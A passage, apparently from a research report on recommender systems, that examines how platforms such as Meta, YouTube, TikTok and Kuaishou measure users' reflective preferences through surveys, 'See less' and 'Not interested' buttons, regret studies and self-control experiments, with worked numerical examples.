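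Netflix moved in the other direction and replaced its five stars with a thumb up or down. Sengupta and colleagues report that the company gave two reasons. The simpler question brought in many more ratings, and it flattened the distinction people draw between "guilty pleasures" and "great films", which brought ratings closer to what people went on to watch. The change was sensible for predicting viewing, but the stars had been recording some of that distinction, which is close to what surveys of reflective preferences are meant to detect.

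Platforms often offer five answer options and then reduce the responses to two categories. Meta does this with its interest question to make modeling easier and reduce noise. The extra options may still help people place their answer, but the model's training data no longer distinguishes a delighted viewer from a mildly pleased one. Google's *Rating scales*, a help page for its survey tool, describes a long-running debate over whether to use five or seven points and whether the number should be odd or even. It recommends running the same question with a couple of different scales and comparing the results.

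A scale with an odd number of points has a neutral middle. Bakhshi and colleagues included one so that people with mixed feelings would not have to pick a side. Kuaishou's "uncertain" option is for people who lack confidence in their own judgment, rather than those with a settled but lukewarm opinion. The 2024 version of Kuaishou's survey, described in *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), had no "uncertain" option, so doubtful viewers had to choose yes or no, or ignore the card.

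Platforms treat neutral answers differently. Bakhshi and colleagues left them out when training their model, because including them made it worse at telling good posts from bad. TikTok keeps them. Its model estimates the chance that someone will answer "I don't like it", so it groups "neither like nor dislike" with "I like it". Under this rule, a feed of videos that people feel neutral about would score as well as a feed of videos they love.

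### Careless answers and misread questions

Some people tap whatever is nearest to get rid of the card. Imagine two videos that 80% and 50% of careful viewers would rate 4 or 5, and suppose that one respondent in five taps at random. A random tap hits 4 or 5 two times in five, so the platform would record

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%

The true difference of 30 points has shrunk to 24. If the careless people all tap the top button and that button is always a 5, the figures become 84% and 60%, so both videos look better than they are. Bakhshi and colleagues presented the answers in random order, which prevents this inflation but cannot restore the lost six points. They also let people skip the survey, so those in a hurry had an alternative to tapping at random, and kept a playable thumbnail above the question in case people had forgotten the video.

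Even attentive people can misunderstand a question, so Bakhshi and colleagues held cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer. They asked eight Americans, half of whom rarely used the platform, what the question meant to them, which video they had in mind, how they decided on a rating and whether they could easily find an option that fitted. Each interview lasted about half an hour. Seven of the eight consistently distinguished the question about returning from the "worth your time" and interest questions.

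Eight interviews are enough to catch most misunderstandings, according to the survey literature that Bakhshi and colleagues cite, but too few to show how common each misunderstanding is. People who spend half an hour on one question can also draw distinctions that they would miss when answering it between two videos. All eight participants were American, while the survey ran in 18 countries.

For the other languages, the researchers relied on back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back into English, then comparing the result with the original. This can catch a changed meaning, but it does not show whether people in different countries use a scale in the same way, or whether the step from "mostly" to "completely" is as large in Portuguese as in English. Yu and colleagues found that language, region and device were the most important inputs to TikTok's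 model of survey answers. People in different places do like different videos, so this does not prove a translation problem, but a model trained on the answers cannot separate differences in taste from differences in rating habits.

Platforms also check answers against behavior. At Kuaishou, people who chose "dissatisfied" had engaged with that video less than they usually did, and people who chose "satisfied" had engaged more. *Towards End-to-End Alignment* presents this as a sign that the answers are valid. Bakhshi and colleagues instead emphasize that answers to their question share little information with likes, comments or viewing time, which they take as a sign that the question adds something new. Both arguments have limits, because a survey would be unnecessary if its answers matched behavior perfectly, and answers with no relation to behavior might be random taps. Zhang and colleagues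 offer more useful evidence from the 2024 Kuaishou data. The platform counts a video as clicked once someone has watched it for long enough, and viewers said they were not satisfied with many of these videos.

### Is a quick answer a reflective one?

People can tap an answer on a survey card with very little of the thought that sets reflective preferences apart. Even Sengupta and colleagues' paid participants took only about four seconds to look at a picture and answer a five-point question, and they got faster as they went on. An answer given in a second or two could carry the own-group bias that Agan and colleagues found in a recommender trained on hurried choices.

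People also answer while still in the mood the video created. Meta counts this as an advantage. Bakhshi and colleagues show the question immediately after the video so that people still remember it and their emotional response is fresh. Facebook took a different view in 2021, when Gupta wrote that its survey approach gave a more complete picture and noted that it "largely occurs outside the immediate reaction to a post". If the aim is to correct for impulse, a fresh emotional response has a drawback, because someone who has just watched a stranger being humiliated may be thoroughly satisfied with the video.

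On the other hand, a card asking whether the last video was worth their time makes people stop and judge it, if only briefly, which System 1 in the two-selves model never does. It also lets them express disapproval, which watching and liking do not. Zhang and colleagues add that survey answers are private, whereas people can see how many likes a post already has and may partly follow the crowd when they like it.

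The standard a question asks viewers to apply may matter as much as the time they spend answering. Viewers can answer "Are you satisfied?" from a feeling, but "Is this kind of post good for the world?" is harder to answer that way because it requires them to think about someone else. A follow-up question about reasons prompts more thought, since it is hard to explain a rating without thinking about it. This suggests that platforms could get more reflection from the same small card by choosing the question well, although quick answers to a demanding question may simply be careless.

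A survey card about one video cannot show how a viewer feels about the evening as a whole. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering vice-president at Google, links YouTube's surveys to this problem in AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, where he talks about wishing afterwards that one had gone to bed or read a book. Someone might sincerely give four stars to each of thirty videos and still wish they had stopped after ten. A longer pause before each rating would not reveal this, because the problem is the number of videos.

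An experiment could settle whether delay changes people's opinions of single posts, but published comparisons of immediate and delayed ratings of the same posts are hard to find. A platform could randomly ask some viewers about a video at once and others the next day, showing the thumbnail as a reminder. It should not ask the same person twice, because people tend to repeat their first answer. If the two groups ranked videos alike, the immediate answers, which are easier to collect, would be enough. If the next-day group ranked angry clips lower and tutorials higher, the platform could keep collecting immediate answers in large numbers and, if it trusted the later opinion more, use a small sample of delayed answers to correct them.

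## "See less" and "not interested" buttons

Users can object to a post by pressing a button such as "See less" or "Not interested", even if they never receive a survey. They can press these buttons at any time, while the platform decides when a survey appears. Platforms also promise that pressing the buttons will change the feed, but usually make no such promise about answering surveys.

People have a reason to use these buttons sincerely, because pressing "See less" on a celebrity video may remove such videos from their feed. But it is hard to interpret when someone doesn't press the button. They may have enjoyed the post, not cared enough to object or never found the button. Surveys partly avoid this problem because the platform knows whom it asked.

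### One press on Facebook

Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced the "Show less" and "Show more" buttons. Pressing either one changes the scores of that post and similar ones. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still describes the change as temporary and gives no duration.

The difficult part is working out which posts are similar. In an engineering post from October 2022, Meta (2022) gives the example of someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. They may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. The software deals with the press as follows:

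1. A neural network represents each user and each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The user's numbers summarize their tastes, and the post's numbers summarize its content.
2. Meta first trains the network to predict likes and shares, because these are plentiful. Someone may like posts every day but press "Show less" once a month.
3. Meta then continues the training on the presses themselves, so the network can apply what it learned from likes.
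4. The press changes the user's embedding. For each new post, the network predicts whether this person would be more likely to choose "Show more" or "Show less", and the prediction affects the ranking.

If the person often likes other posts about cars, the network will presumably attribute the press to the cousin.

Meta trains its network to predict presses of "Show more" using only the cases where a user pressed "Show more" or "Show less". Models of engagement usually also treat ignored posts as negative examples, but hardly anyone presses either button, so the predicted chances would be too small to affect the ranking. Suppose that 10,000 people see each of two posts. The first gets six presses of "Show more" and two of "Show less", and the second gets two and six. If ignoring a post counted as a negative, the predicted chances of "Show more" would be 0.06% and 0.02%. Training only on the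 presses gives 75% and 25%.

This also lets Meta use likes and other activity to predict what people who have never pressed either button would choose. Those predictions depend on the presses of people with similar histories, and they will be wrong if people who press have different tastes from people who don't. Researchers can partly correct a survey for this problem because they know who didn't respond, but they don't have that information for the buttons because nobody was asked to press them.

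### How many people press

Cunningham and colleagues' figure of at most a few percent of users partly reflects how platforms design and present their controls. They cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts, which 0.72% of people turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default. Many of those 35% may have had no strong opinion, but the gap shows that a low usage rate is weak evidence of what people want. Other Meta documents reported that young users rarely change their settings.

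Many people also don't know that the buttons exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of adult YouTube users in the US. About 44% had not known about "Not interested", and only 35% had known about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them.

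People also tend to give more feedback when the buttons are easier to reach. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a one-click "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. YouTube's own buttons take at least two clicks from a recommendation. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reported that people with the new button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. This difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data noisy. Among participants who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The button did not detectably change how much people watched. One platform at the workshop reported raising participation as much as tenfold by making controls more visible or prompting people to use them.

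### Do the buttons change the feed?

Mozilla also used its extension to run an experiment from December 2021 to June 2022. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 22,722 participants were randomly assigned to six groups. In four groups, pressing "Stop Recommending" secretly sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or the removal of the video from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, which let Mozilla separate the effect of the signal from anything else people did after deciding they disliked a video. The sixth group had no button. In all, 6,147 participants rejected at least one video.

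Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a pair "bad" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the similarity of the rest, about 163 million in all. In the group whose button did nothing, about 2.3% of pairs were bad.

Liu and colleagues used simulated users instead of volunteers. In August 2022 they ran 140 YouTube accounts, each watching 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. Each account then repeated a single strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" whenever the homepage offered a video from a listed channel on the topic. The researchers compared the topic's share of the homepage before and after. The table compares their results with the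 Mozilla figures Engadget reported.

| Signal | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45%, depending on which video the account disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies rank the buttons in nearly opposite orders. One likely reason is that the simulated accounts were more persistent. They objected to one topic again and again and did nothing else, while Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube normally. "Not interested" may be a weak signal that adds up over many presses, whereas "Don't recommend channel" is a clear instruction that takes effect immediately but covers less. In the simulation, it removed nearly all videos from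 the rejected channels, but 16% to 24% of the homepage still consisted of videos on the same topic from other channels.

The studies also looked at different parts of YouTube. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, and Mozilla found the buttons somewhat less effective there than on the homepage. Mozilla's averages include both places, which would lower them. The 88% is also a rough figure, because it rests on five accounts per topic with ten recommendations each, so one video changes a topic's share by two percentage points.

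YouTube disputed Mozilla's standard. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla accepted that one press should not necessarily suppress a whole topic. But YouTube's answer doesn't explain why some people who pressed "Don't recommend channel" still received videos from that channel, at about a quarter of the rate in the group whose button did nothing. A few of them may have gone back to the channel on their own, but Mozilla doubted that this accounted for every case.

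### TikTok and the problem of relapse

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to test TikTok's phone app on accounts with identical histories. They trained an account by watching videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied its watch history to several new accounts. Later differences between the new accounts' feeds should therefore come mostly from how each account was used afterwards.

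In the first test, copies of a cooking account went through 200 more videos each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed when the copies kept watching cooking videos, 16% when they skipped them and 4.75% when they marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share of cooking videos in the feed of an account with no history of interest in cooking. Across 15 longer runs on the three topics, "Not Interested" did significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. The accounts watched each video before marking it, so the button worked even though watching a video signals interest in it. TikTok places the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

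Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They called it a relapse if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that continued to object. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in five after "Not Interested".

A platform can reasonably infer that someone who watches cooking videos again is interested in cooking again. The same inference is more troubling when someone watches betting videos again after pressing "Not Interested" because they were trying to stop gambling. In the two-selves model, System 2 pressed the button and System 1 watched the next video, so a feed that treats the latest behavior as the best evidence gives priority to System 1's choice. Accounts relapsed least on betting, with two relapses in five runs after skipping and one in five after "Not Interested".

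Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real people have many interests and are less consistent than these accounts. They add that a statistically significant reduction can still fall short of what users expect. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results on the platform were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the pattern, in which "Not Interested" usually works better than skipping but its effect can wear off.

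### Using presses to rank other people's feeds

Even a few presses can be useful in ranking for everyone if they identify posts that many people would dislike. Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook analysis from 2022, which found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook nevertheless trained a model, called "p(dislike)", on light negative feedback such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and tested it in ranking. Compared with the control group, survey measures improved for whether posts were worth people's time (by 3.3%), helped them understand political issues (3.9%) and led to useful political discussions (4.3%). The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

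This is encouraging because the presses and the surveys are separate sources of evidence. A model trained on the presses improved the survey answers, which would be unlikely if people mostly pressed the X by accident or on a whim. The published summary doesn't include retention results.

People have little reason to press these buttons dishonestly when a press affects only their own feed, but if it also lowers a post for other people, an organized group can use it against a rival. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed tweets to benefit their own accounts or a cause. Some platforms respond by capping how much these signals count. If a platform counts at most 50 reports on any post, 500 people who organize to report a rival have no more effect than 50 would, but the same limit applies to 500 strangers who each report a post because they find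 it cruel.

Platforms have also explored giving each user a trust score, which helps decide whether a report should lower a post's ranking immediately or send the post to a human reviewer. Another option is to consider who objects as well as how many people do. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of people, totaled for each posting account, identified low-quality content. Such varied reactions should be harder for a single organized group to imitate.

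### Estimating the value of a like from a rare press

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) used a rarely pressed button, "See less often", to estimate how much each kind of engagement reveals about what people value. The button appeared on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Users could also click on a notification, read the tweet, like it or reply to it.

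The method treats value as something hidden. Either the user valued the notification or they didn't, and the platform sees only what they did. "See less often" serves as the anchor, the one action whose meaning the researchers fix in advance, by assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They did not choose liking as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The method makes three formal assumptions about the anchor:

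- People are more or less likely to press it depending on whether they value the notification, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing it does not influence any of the other actions. It is usually the last thing a user does.
- Once someone has pressed it, their earlier actions, such as clicking, add no further information about whether they valued the notification.

The researchers also have to draw a diagram of which actions influence which others and assume a starting share of valued notifications, which they set at half.

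Take an invented set of 10,000 notifications, of which 5,000 are therefore valued and 5,000 are not. If users press "See less often" on 200 of them, all 200 are among the unvalued ones, so the press rate there is 4%. For any group of notifications, the method then estimates

number not valued = number of presses ÷ press rate among unvalued notifications

For 500 liked notifications with 9 presses, dividing the presses by 0.04 gives an estimate of 225 that people didn't value. For 2,000 clicked notifications with 120 presses, the same calculation gives 3,000, which is impossible because it exceeds the number clicked.

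The calculation fails because people often click on a tweet to see what it is before they object to it, so clicking itself makes them more likely to press "See less often". This happened on Twitter, where the simplest model produced negative probabilities for most actions. The estimates became sensible only after the researchers added to the model the effect of clicking or opening a notification on pressing the button.

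Correcting for the link requires the press rate among unvalued notifications that people clicked, which means knowing how many of these there were. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this number from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that people valued none of them. If people clicked 16% of the random notifications, they should also have clicked 16% of the 5,000 unvalued ones, or 800. With 120 presses, the press rate for these 800 is 15%. Since people have to open a tweet before they can like it or reply to it, the same rate applies to unvalued tweets that they liked or replied to.

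| Action | Notifications | Presses of "See less often" | Estimated number not valued | Estimated share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2,000 | 120 | 800 | 60% |
| Reply | 300 | 15 | 100 | 67% |
| Like | 500 | 9 | 60 | 88% |

On three days of real data, the full model estimated that people valued 65% of the notifications they clicked on, 77% of those where they watched a video and 93% of those they replied to. A long stay in the app was strong evidence that the user valued a notification if it had brought them there (91%), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app (64%). The weighted sum of actions that platforms normally use cannot express this dependence on context.

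The 93% for replies shows the weakness of the method. In the later study of X by Epstein and colleagues, replies matched people's values less than any other kind of engagement. Someone who replies in anger may be very unlikely to press "See less often", because they want to keep arguing, and the model then counts their angry reply as a sign of value. The method measures how rarely people object to something, which is narrower than whether they would endorse it on reflection.

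Meta notes that people sometimes like a post and then press "Show less", perhaps because they have seen enough posts of that kind, which contradicts the anchor's assumption that a press always means no value. Users who don't know about the button never press it, so whatever they do most will look more valuable than it is. The researchers also point out that if Twitter had chosen its non-random notifications to attract clicks, people would click on them more for reasons unrelated to value, and the comparison with random notifications would overestimate the value of clicks.

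Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether the estimates were in a plausible order. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a much better test, but did not do so in the paper.

### Explicit signals in European guidance

In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, issued under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission advises platforms that recommend content to young people to prioritize explicit signals, such as selected topics, survey answers and reports, over signals inferred from engagement, such as viewing time and clicks. It also advises platforms to let minors reset their recommended feeds. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

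A reset would help in cases like the TikTok test accounts, whose old interests came back as soon as they started watching again. Giving priority to explicit signals is harder because young users rarely change their settings. Unless a platform prompts them, asks them to choose topics when they join or surveys them, it will have few explicit signals and will still have to rank most of their feed in some other way.

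## Surveys of regret and bad experiences

People can press "Not interested" only while a post is in front of them, but some objections become clear later, such as to an hour lost before bed. Researchers therefore ask people whether they regret seeing a video or spending the time they did. Platforms also ask users whether they had bad experiences, such as bullying, over the past week.

### Regret as a comparison

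Regret theory, which comes from the economics of choice, explains regret as the result of comparing what you chose with what you could have chosen instead. Cho, Choi and colleagues apply it to phone use in *Reflect, not Regret*. People may regret opening an app if the best alternative would have been more rewarding, whereas they are dissatisfied in the moment whenever the app itself is unrewarding. A student can therefore enjoy a comedy clip at 2 a.m. but regret watching it because of an exam at nine, or be bored by a clip in a waiting room but not regret it because they had nothing better to do. The participants, mostly students, said they regretted using their phones when they could have been studying, sleeping or talking to people at a meal.

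Regret depends on what people imagine they would otherwise have done, so hindsight can affect it. Someone may believe at bedtime that they would have written an essay if they had not opened TikTok, when they would actually have watched television. Later events can also change how much they regret the time, since half an hour on TikTok can seem worse after a failed exam than it did the evening before.

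Researchers have asked about regret at different times. Cho and colleagues asked as soon as a session ended and removed the question after five minutes, to record only immediate regret. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, waited until 8 p.m., to give people time to weigh the alternatives, and showed them screenshots of the day's sessions. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, accepted answers up to an hour after a session and found that the delay had almost no correlation with the rating (−0.01). Waiting up to an hour therefore seems harmless, but this result does not show how people would feel the next morning or a month later.

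Psychologists cited by Guo and colleagues found that people's biggest regrets in the short term are about things they did, and in the long term about things they failed to do. Someone surveyed tonight may regret an hour of scrolling, but in ten years they may regret never having learned the guitar and not connect that with an app.

### Mozilla's collection of regretted videos

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes an earlier version of the browser extension that later carried the "Stop Recommending" button. Volunteers who regretted watching a video could click an icon, choose a category, rate the severity and add a comment. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could decide for themselves what counted. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people contributed data, but only 1,662 of them, about 4%, submitted reports, for a total of 3,362.

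Recommendations had led people to 71% of the reported videos. This figure means little alone, because YouTube has said that recommendations drive at least 70% of all viewing time. The rate at which volunteers reported videos is better evidence. It was 13.9 per 10,000 for videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 per 10,000 for videos they found by searching. Some of this difference may arise because people who search for a video know what to expect.

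Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that, under YouTube's own guidelines, roughly 12% of the videos should not have been on the platform or should not have been recommended. Most regretted videos therefore broke no rule, so a platform that looked only for violations would miss them. One volunteer who mainly watched wilderness survival videos complained of repeatedly being shown extreme right-wing channels. Reported videos had a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for the videos volunteers had watched just before them.

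The volunteers had joined a campaign that already blamed YouTube's algorithm, so many presumably expected to find something objectionable. Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may not resemble other users and that people may differ in what they choose to report. It left two volunteers out of the analysis because they had filed 231 and 109 reports, while the next most active person had filed 65. The reporting rate was 17.5 per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. This could mean that YouTube recommends worse videos in other languages, or that people in those countries are more willing to report videos.

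### Which parts of an app people regret

Cho and colleagues studied which parts of an app people regret using, since the same app can hold private messages, friends' posts and an endless supply of videos from strangers. They installed software on the phones of 29 Android users in South Korea, with an average age of 22, that recognized 43 features across Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. After some sessions, participants saw a timeline of the features they had just used and were asked to tap the ones they regretted. The software sampled short and long sessions at all hours, because a purely random sample would have been mostly quick checks.

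People answered 96% of the prompts. They regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions, and in six out of ten of those they regretted only a part. The share of sessions with some regret was 41.9% for Instagram, 33.2% for Facebook, 22.0% for YouTube and 18.1% for KakaoTalk.

Cho and colleagues' figure is far higher than Mozilla's, which comes to about 0.1% of videos. Their figure is per session, and a session can contain many videos. Their participants also only had to tap a prompt, while Mozilla's volunteers had to decide to file a report. Asking people what they regret may also make them more likely to feel regret. Neither study gives a true rate of regret on YouTube, but each can be used to compare parts of the platform.

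People seldom regretted messaging, searching or posting, but more often regretted viewing feeds. Instagram Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, brought more regret than ordinary posts from the same accounts. Some people flicked through Stories just to clear the markers for unseen ones. Others opened Instagram to search but were distracted by the suggested posts beside the search box, or kept watching one more short video. Scoring each post separately would miss the extra regret from Stories, because it comes from the deadline and the markers, not from what friends post.

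Guo and colleagues followed 17 American Android users for a week in 2024. Their software took a screenshot every five seconds during sampled sessions, and a language model sorted 34,313 of the screenshots into activities such as messaging or viewing recommended posts. The model agreed with human coders on 79% of a test set. The researchers dropped X because its recommended and followed feeds often look identical in a screenshot.

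People regretted recommended posts and comment threads most, and messaging and searching least. The software had also asked why they were opening each app. They regretted sessions most when they had no particular goal, even more than when they had deliberately set out to browse social media. One participant said Facebook was fine as a break but regrettable as a way of avoiding a task. When people opened a social app to communicate, they ended up mainly doing something else over 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more.

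Short-video apps combine several of these conditions, since people on TikTok mostly watch recommended videos from accounts they don't follow. Ahmed and colleagues collected regret ratings from 1 to 7 after 1,445 sessions by 21 people aged 18 to 33. YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61) had the highest averages, and LinkedIn (1.70) and X (2.53) had the lowest. But the study is weak evidence about short video in particular, because the YouTube figure mixes short and long videos and TikTok was one of six apps that together made up only 18% of sessions.

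Ahmed and colleagues asked people whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The answer predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the effect of session length halved, while the effect of the gap between intended and actual time hardly changed. This fits the two-selves model, in which the harm comes from unwanted scrolling.

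The gap they measured may be distorted, though, because people reported what they had intended only after the session, alongside their regret. Someone who already feels bad about an hour on Instagram may wrongly remember having meant to stay for five minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to ask people how long they had wanted to stay has the same problem. Guo and colleagues avoided it by asking people their purpose when they opened the app, but they found that session length still helped to predict regret.

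### Self-control measured through choices

Economists have tried to measure the same problem without relying on what people say about it. Many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, 2026, a policy brief), but they give up nothing by saying so. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song therefore gave people the means to change their use and recorded what they did. Their 2020 experiment covered about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

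One group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. A person with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit. Over 12 weeks, this group used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 16%. Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over 20 days. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day than people who had never been paid. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

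Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, nearly twice the drop that the limits produced. The estimate comes from an economic model that also allows for habits and for people underestimating their own self-control problems. The 22-minute drop is a direct result of the experiment and doesn't depend on the model. The researchers also asked people how much they would ideally have changed their use over the previous three weeks. These "ideal use" questions resemble a regret survey, with the advantage that the answer is an amount of time.

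Time limits help people who would be better off using an app less while everyone else carries on as before. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied what happens if everyone else stops too. They first asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students stayed, with a real chance that they would be held to their answers. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists often value free products this way, and these sums would suggest that users gain a great deal from both apps.

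The researchers then asked the students to value a deactivation that also covered other students at their university. On average, users were now willing to pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed. They used it anyway, partly because they feared missing out if they were the only ones to leave.

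A regret survey would probably miss this harm. A student asked whether they would rather not have spent the evening on TikTok can truthfully answer no, because the realistic alternative was to be the only person who had not seen what everybody was talking about. In regret theory's terms, other people's use has lowered *b*. The students' answers may not hold for older users, and a four-week break at one university is very different from a world without the platform.

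### Counting bad experiences

Meta has run a continuing survey across Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"). According to a 2020 company document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it measured the percentage of users who reported various experiences in the previous seven days. These experiences included bullying, nudity, inflammatory posts, misinformation, impersonation and links to pages with too many ads. The survey could also measure severity. In one 2020 experiment, Instagram found that users who had received recent changes were no less likely to report bullying than the holdout group, but the bullying they reported was less severe.

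Platforms also have software that detects harassment, but it makes mistakes, and a platform's definition of harassment may not match the user's. For example, a message that is a joke when a friend sends it can be a threat from a former partner.

Counting people also gives very different numbers from counting posts. Suppose that one view in 2,000 is of a bullying post and a person sees 1,500 posts a week. If bullying were spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one such post in a week would be

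1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,500 ≈ 53%

A company could then truthfully report that bullying makes up 0.05% of views while half its users say they saw it that week. In reality, some people see far more bullying than others, so the share of users who see it would be lower than half but still much larger than the share of views.

This gap led to a public dispute over Instagram's own Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, a 2021 survey of about 238,000 users. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that in the survey, roughly one in eight users under 16 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He argued that Meta's published figures, which count content that breaks its rules, hid what teenagers experienced. US states suing Meta have since also relied on the survey.

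Outside researchers can ask similar questions without a platform's help. For its Neely Social Media Index, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California repeatedly surveys a panel of American adults. It asks users of each platform whether, in the past 28 days, they had a negative experience there or saw something they considered bad for the world. It also asks about good experiences, such as learning something useful. Because the questions are the same for every platform, the answers can be compared across companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that the center has replicated many of Meta's internal results, including those on negative experiences with political content.

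The Neely figures are not directly comparable with Meta's, because a longer window catches more events. If someone has a 1% chance of a bad experience each day, independent of other days, the chance of at least one is about 7% over a week and 25% over 28 days. People also forget mild annoyances within days, and they may count a shocking message that arrived before the window opened. These memory errors matter less when a platform compares two randomly assigned groups over the same period, since both groups should make them equally often.

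Ranking changes also affect answers about specific experiences more readily than answers to general questions. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on well-being. In a 2018 test, Facebook's major change to favor "meaningful social interactions" raised the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Such sentiment measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions", according to an internal document. One platform at the workshop reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it much harder to raise general well-being. A 1% average change across all users may also reflect a 10% change for a tenth of them and none for the rest.

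### Which answers could enter a ranking score

To order posts, a platform needs to know which post an answer is about. The table shows how closely each measure meets that requirement.

| Measure | What people judge | Period | Link to single posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's reports | One video | Just watched | Direct |
| Cho and colleagues | One feature of an app | The session just ended | A group of posts |
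| Guo and colleagues | One session | The same day | Every post seen in the session |
| Ahmed and colleagues | One session | The past hour | Every post seen in the session |
| TRIPS and Instagram's survey | Bad experiences | Seven days | Only through a follow-up question or a classifier |
| Neely index | Experiences on each platform | 28 days | None |
| Allcott and colleagues | One's own use of six kinds of app | 12 weeks | None |
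| Bursztyn and colleagues | Whether everyone should leave | Four weeks | None |

A platform could train a model directly on Mozilla's reports, but so few people file them that the model would mostly learn the tastes of the most motivated users. Asking people whether they regret a whole session gets more answers, but less precise ones. If someone regrets an evening of 40 videos, the platform cannot tell whether one video, several or the number of videos caused the regret. It could compare thousands of sessions to find which kinds of video tend to appear in the regretted ones.

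That comparison can mislead because regret also varies with the time of day. Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime ones, even after accounting for session length. A calm video that people like to watch at 2 a.m. would look regrettable because of the hour, so a platform would have to compare sessions at the same time of day or randomly vary which videos it shows. The researchers also predicted whether a session would bring more regret than usual for that person, using no information about the posts, only phone activity from before the session, such as the previous day's screen time. The predictions reached an average AUC of 0.73, but were good enough for practical use, by the researchers' standard, for only 5 of 19 participants. To the extent that regret depends on the hour or on how long someone has already been scrolling,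 reordering posts will do little to reduce it, and a reminder to stop may do more.

Surveys of bad experiences can guide ranking indirectly. If many users report unwanted nudity, a platform can give more weight to its nudity classifier and check whether the reports fall. This is harder when users report feeling worse about their bodies, because the same fitness video may encourage one viewer and distress another. The platform would have to use its weekly survey to ask which post affected each person, and people may struggle to remember.

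A YouTube survey asked people what was wrong with their homepage that day, with answers such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. These answers don't name a particular video, but they identify a fault that ranking could correct for that user.

A platform could adapt the time-limit experiment to compare two versions of a feed, although the economists' measures cannot rank individual posts. The platform could offer the same voluntary limits to a random group of users on each version and measure how many set them and how strict they make them. If more people set limits on one version, that would be evidence of a self-control problem that the platform would miss if it looked only at session length.

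## Experience sampling of mood during social media use

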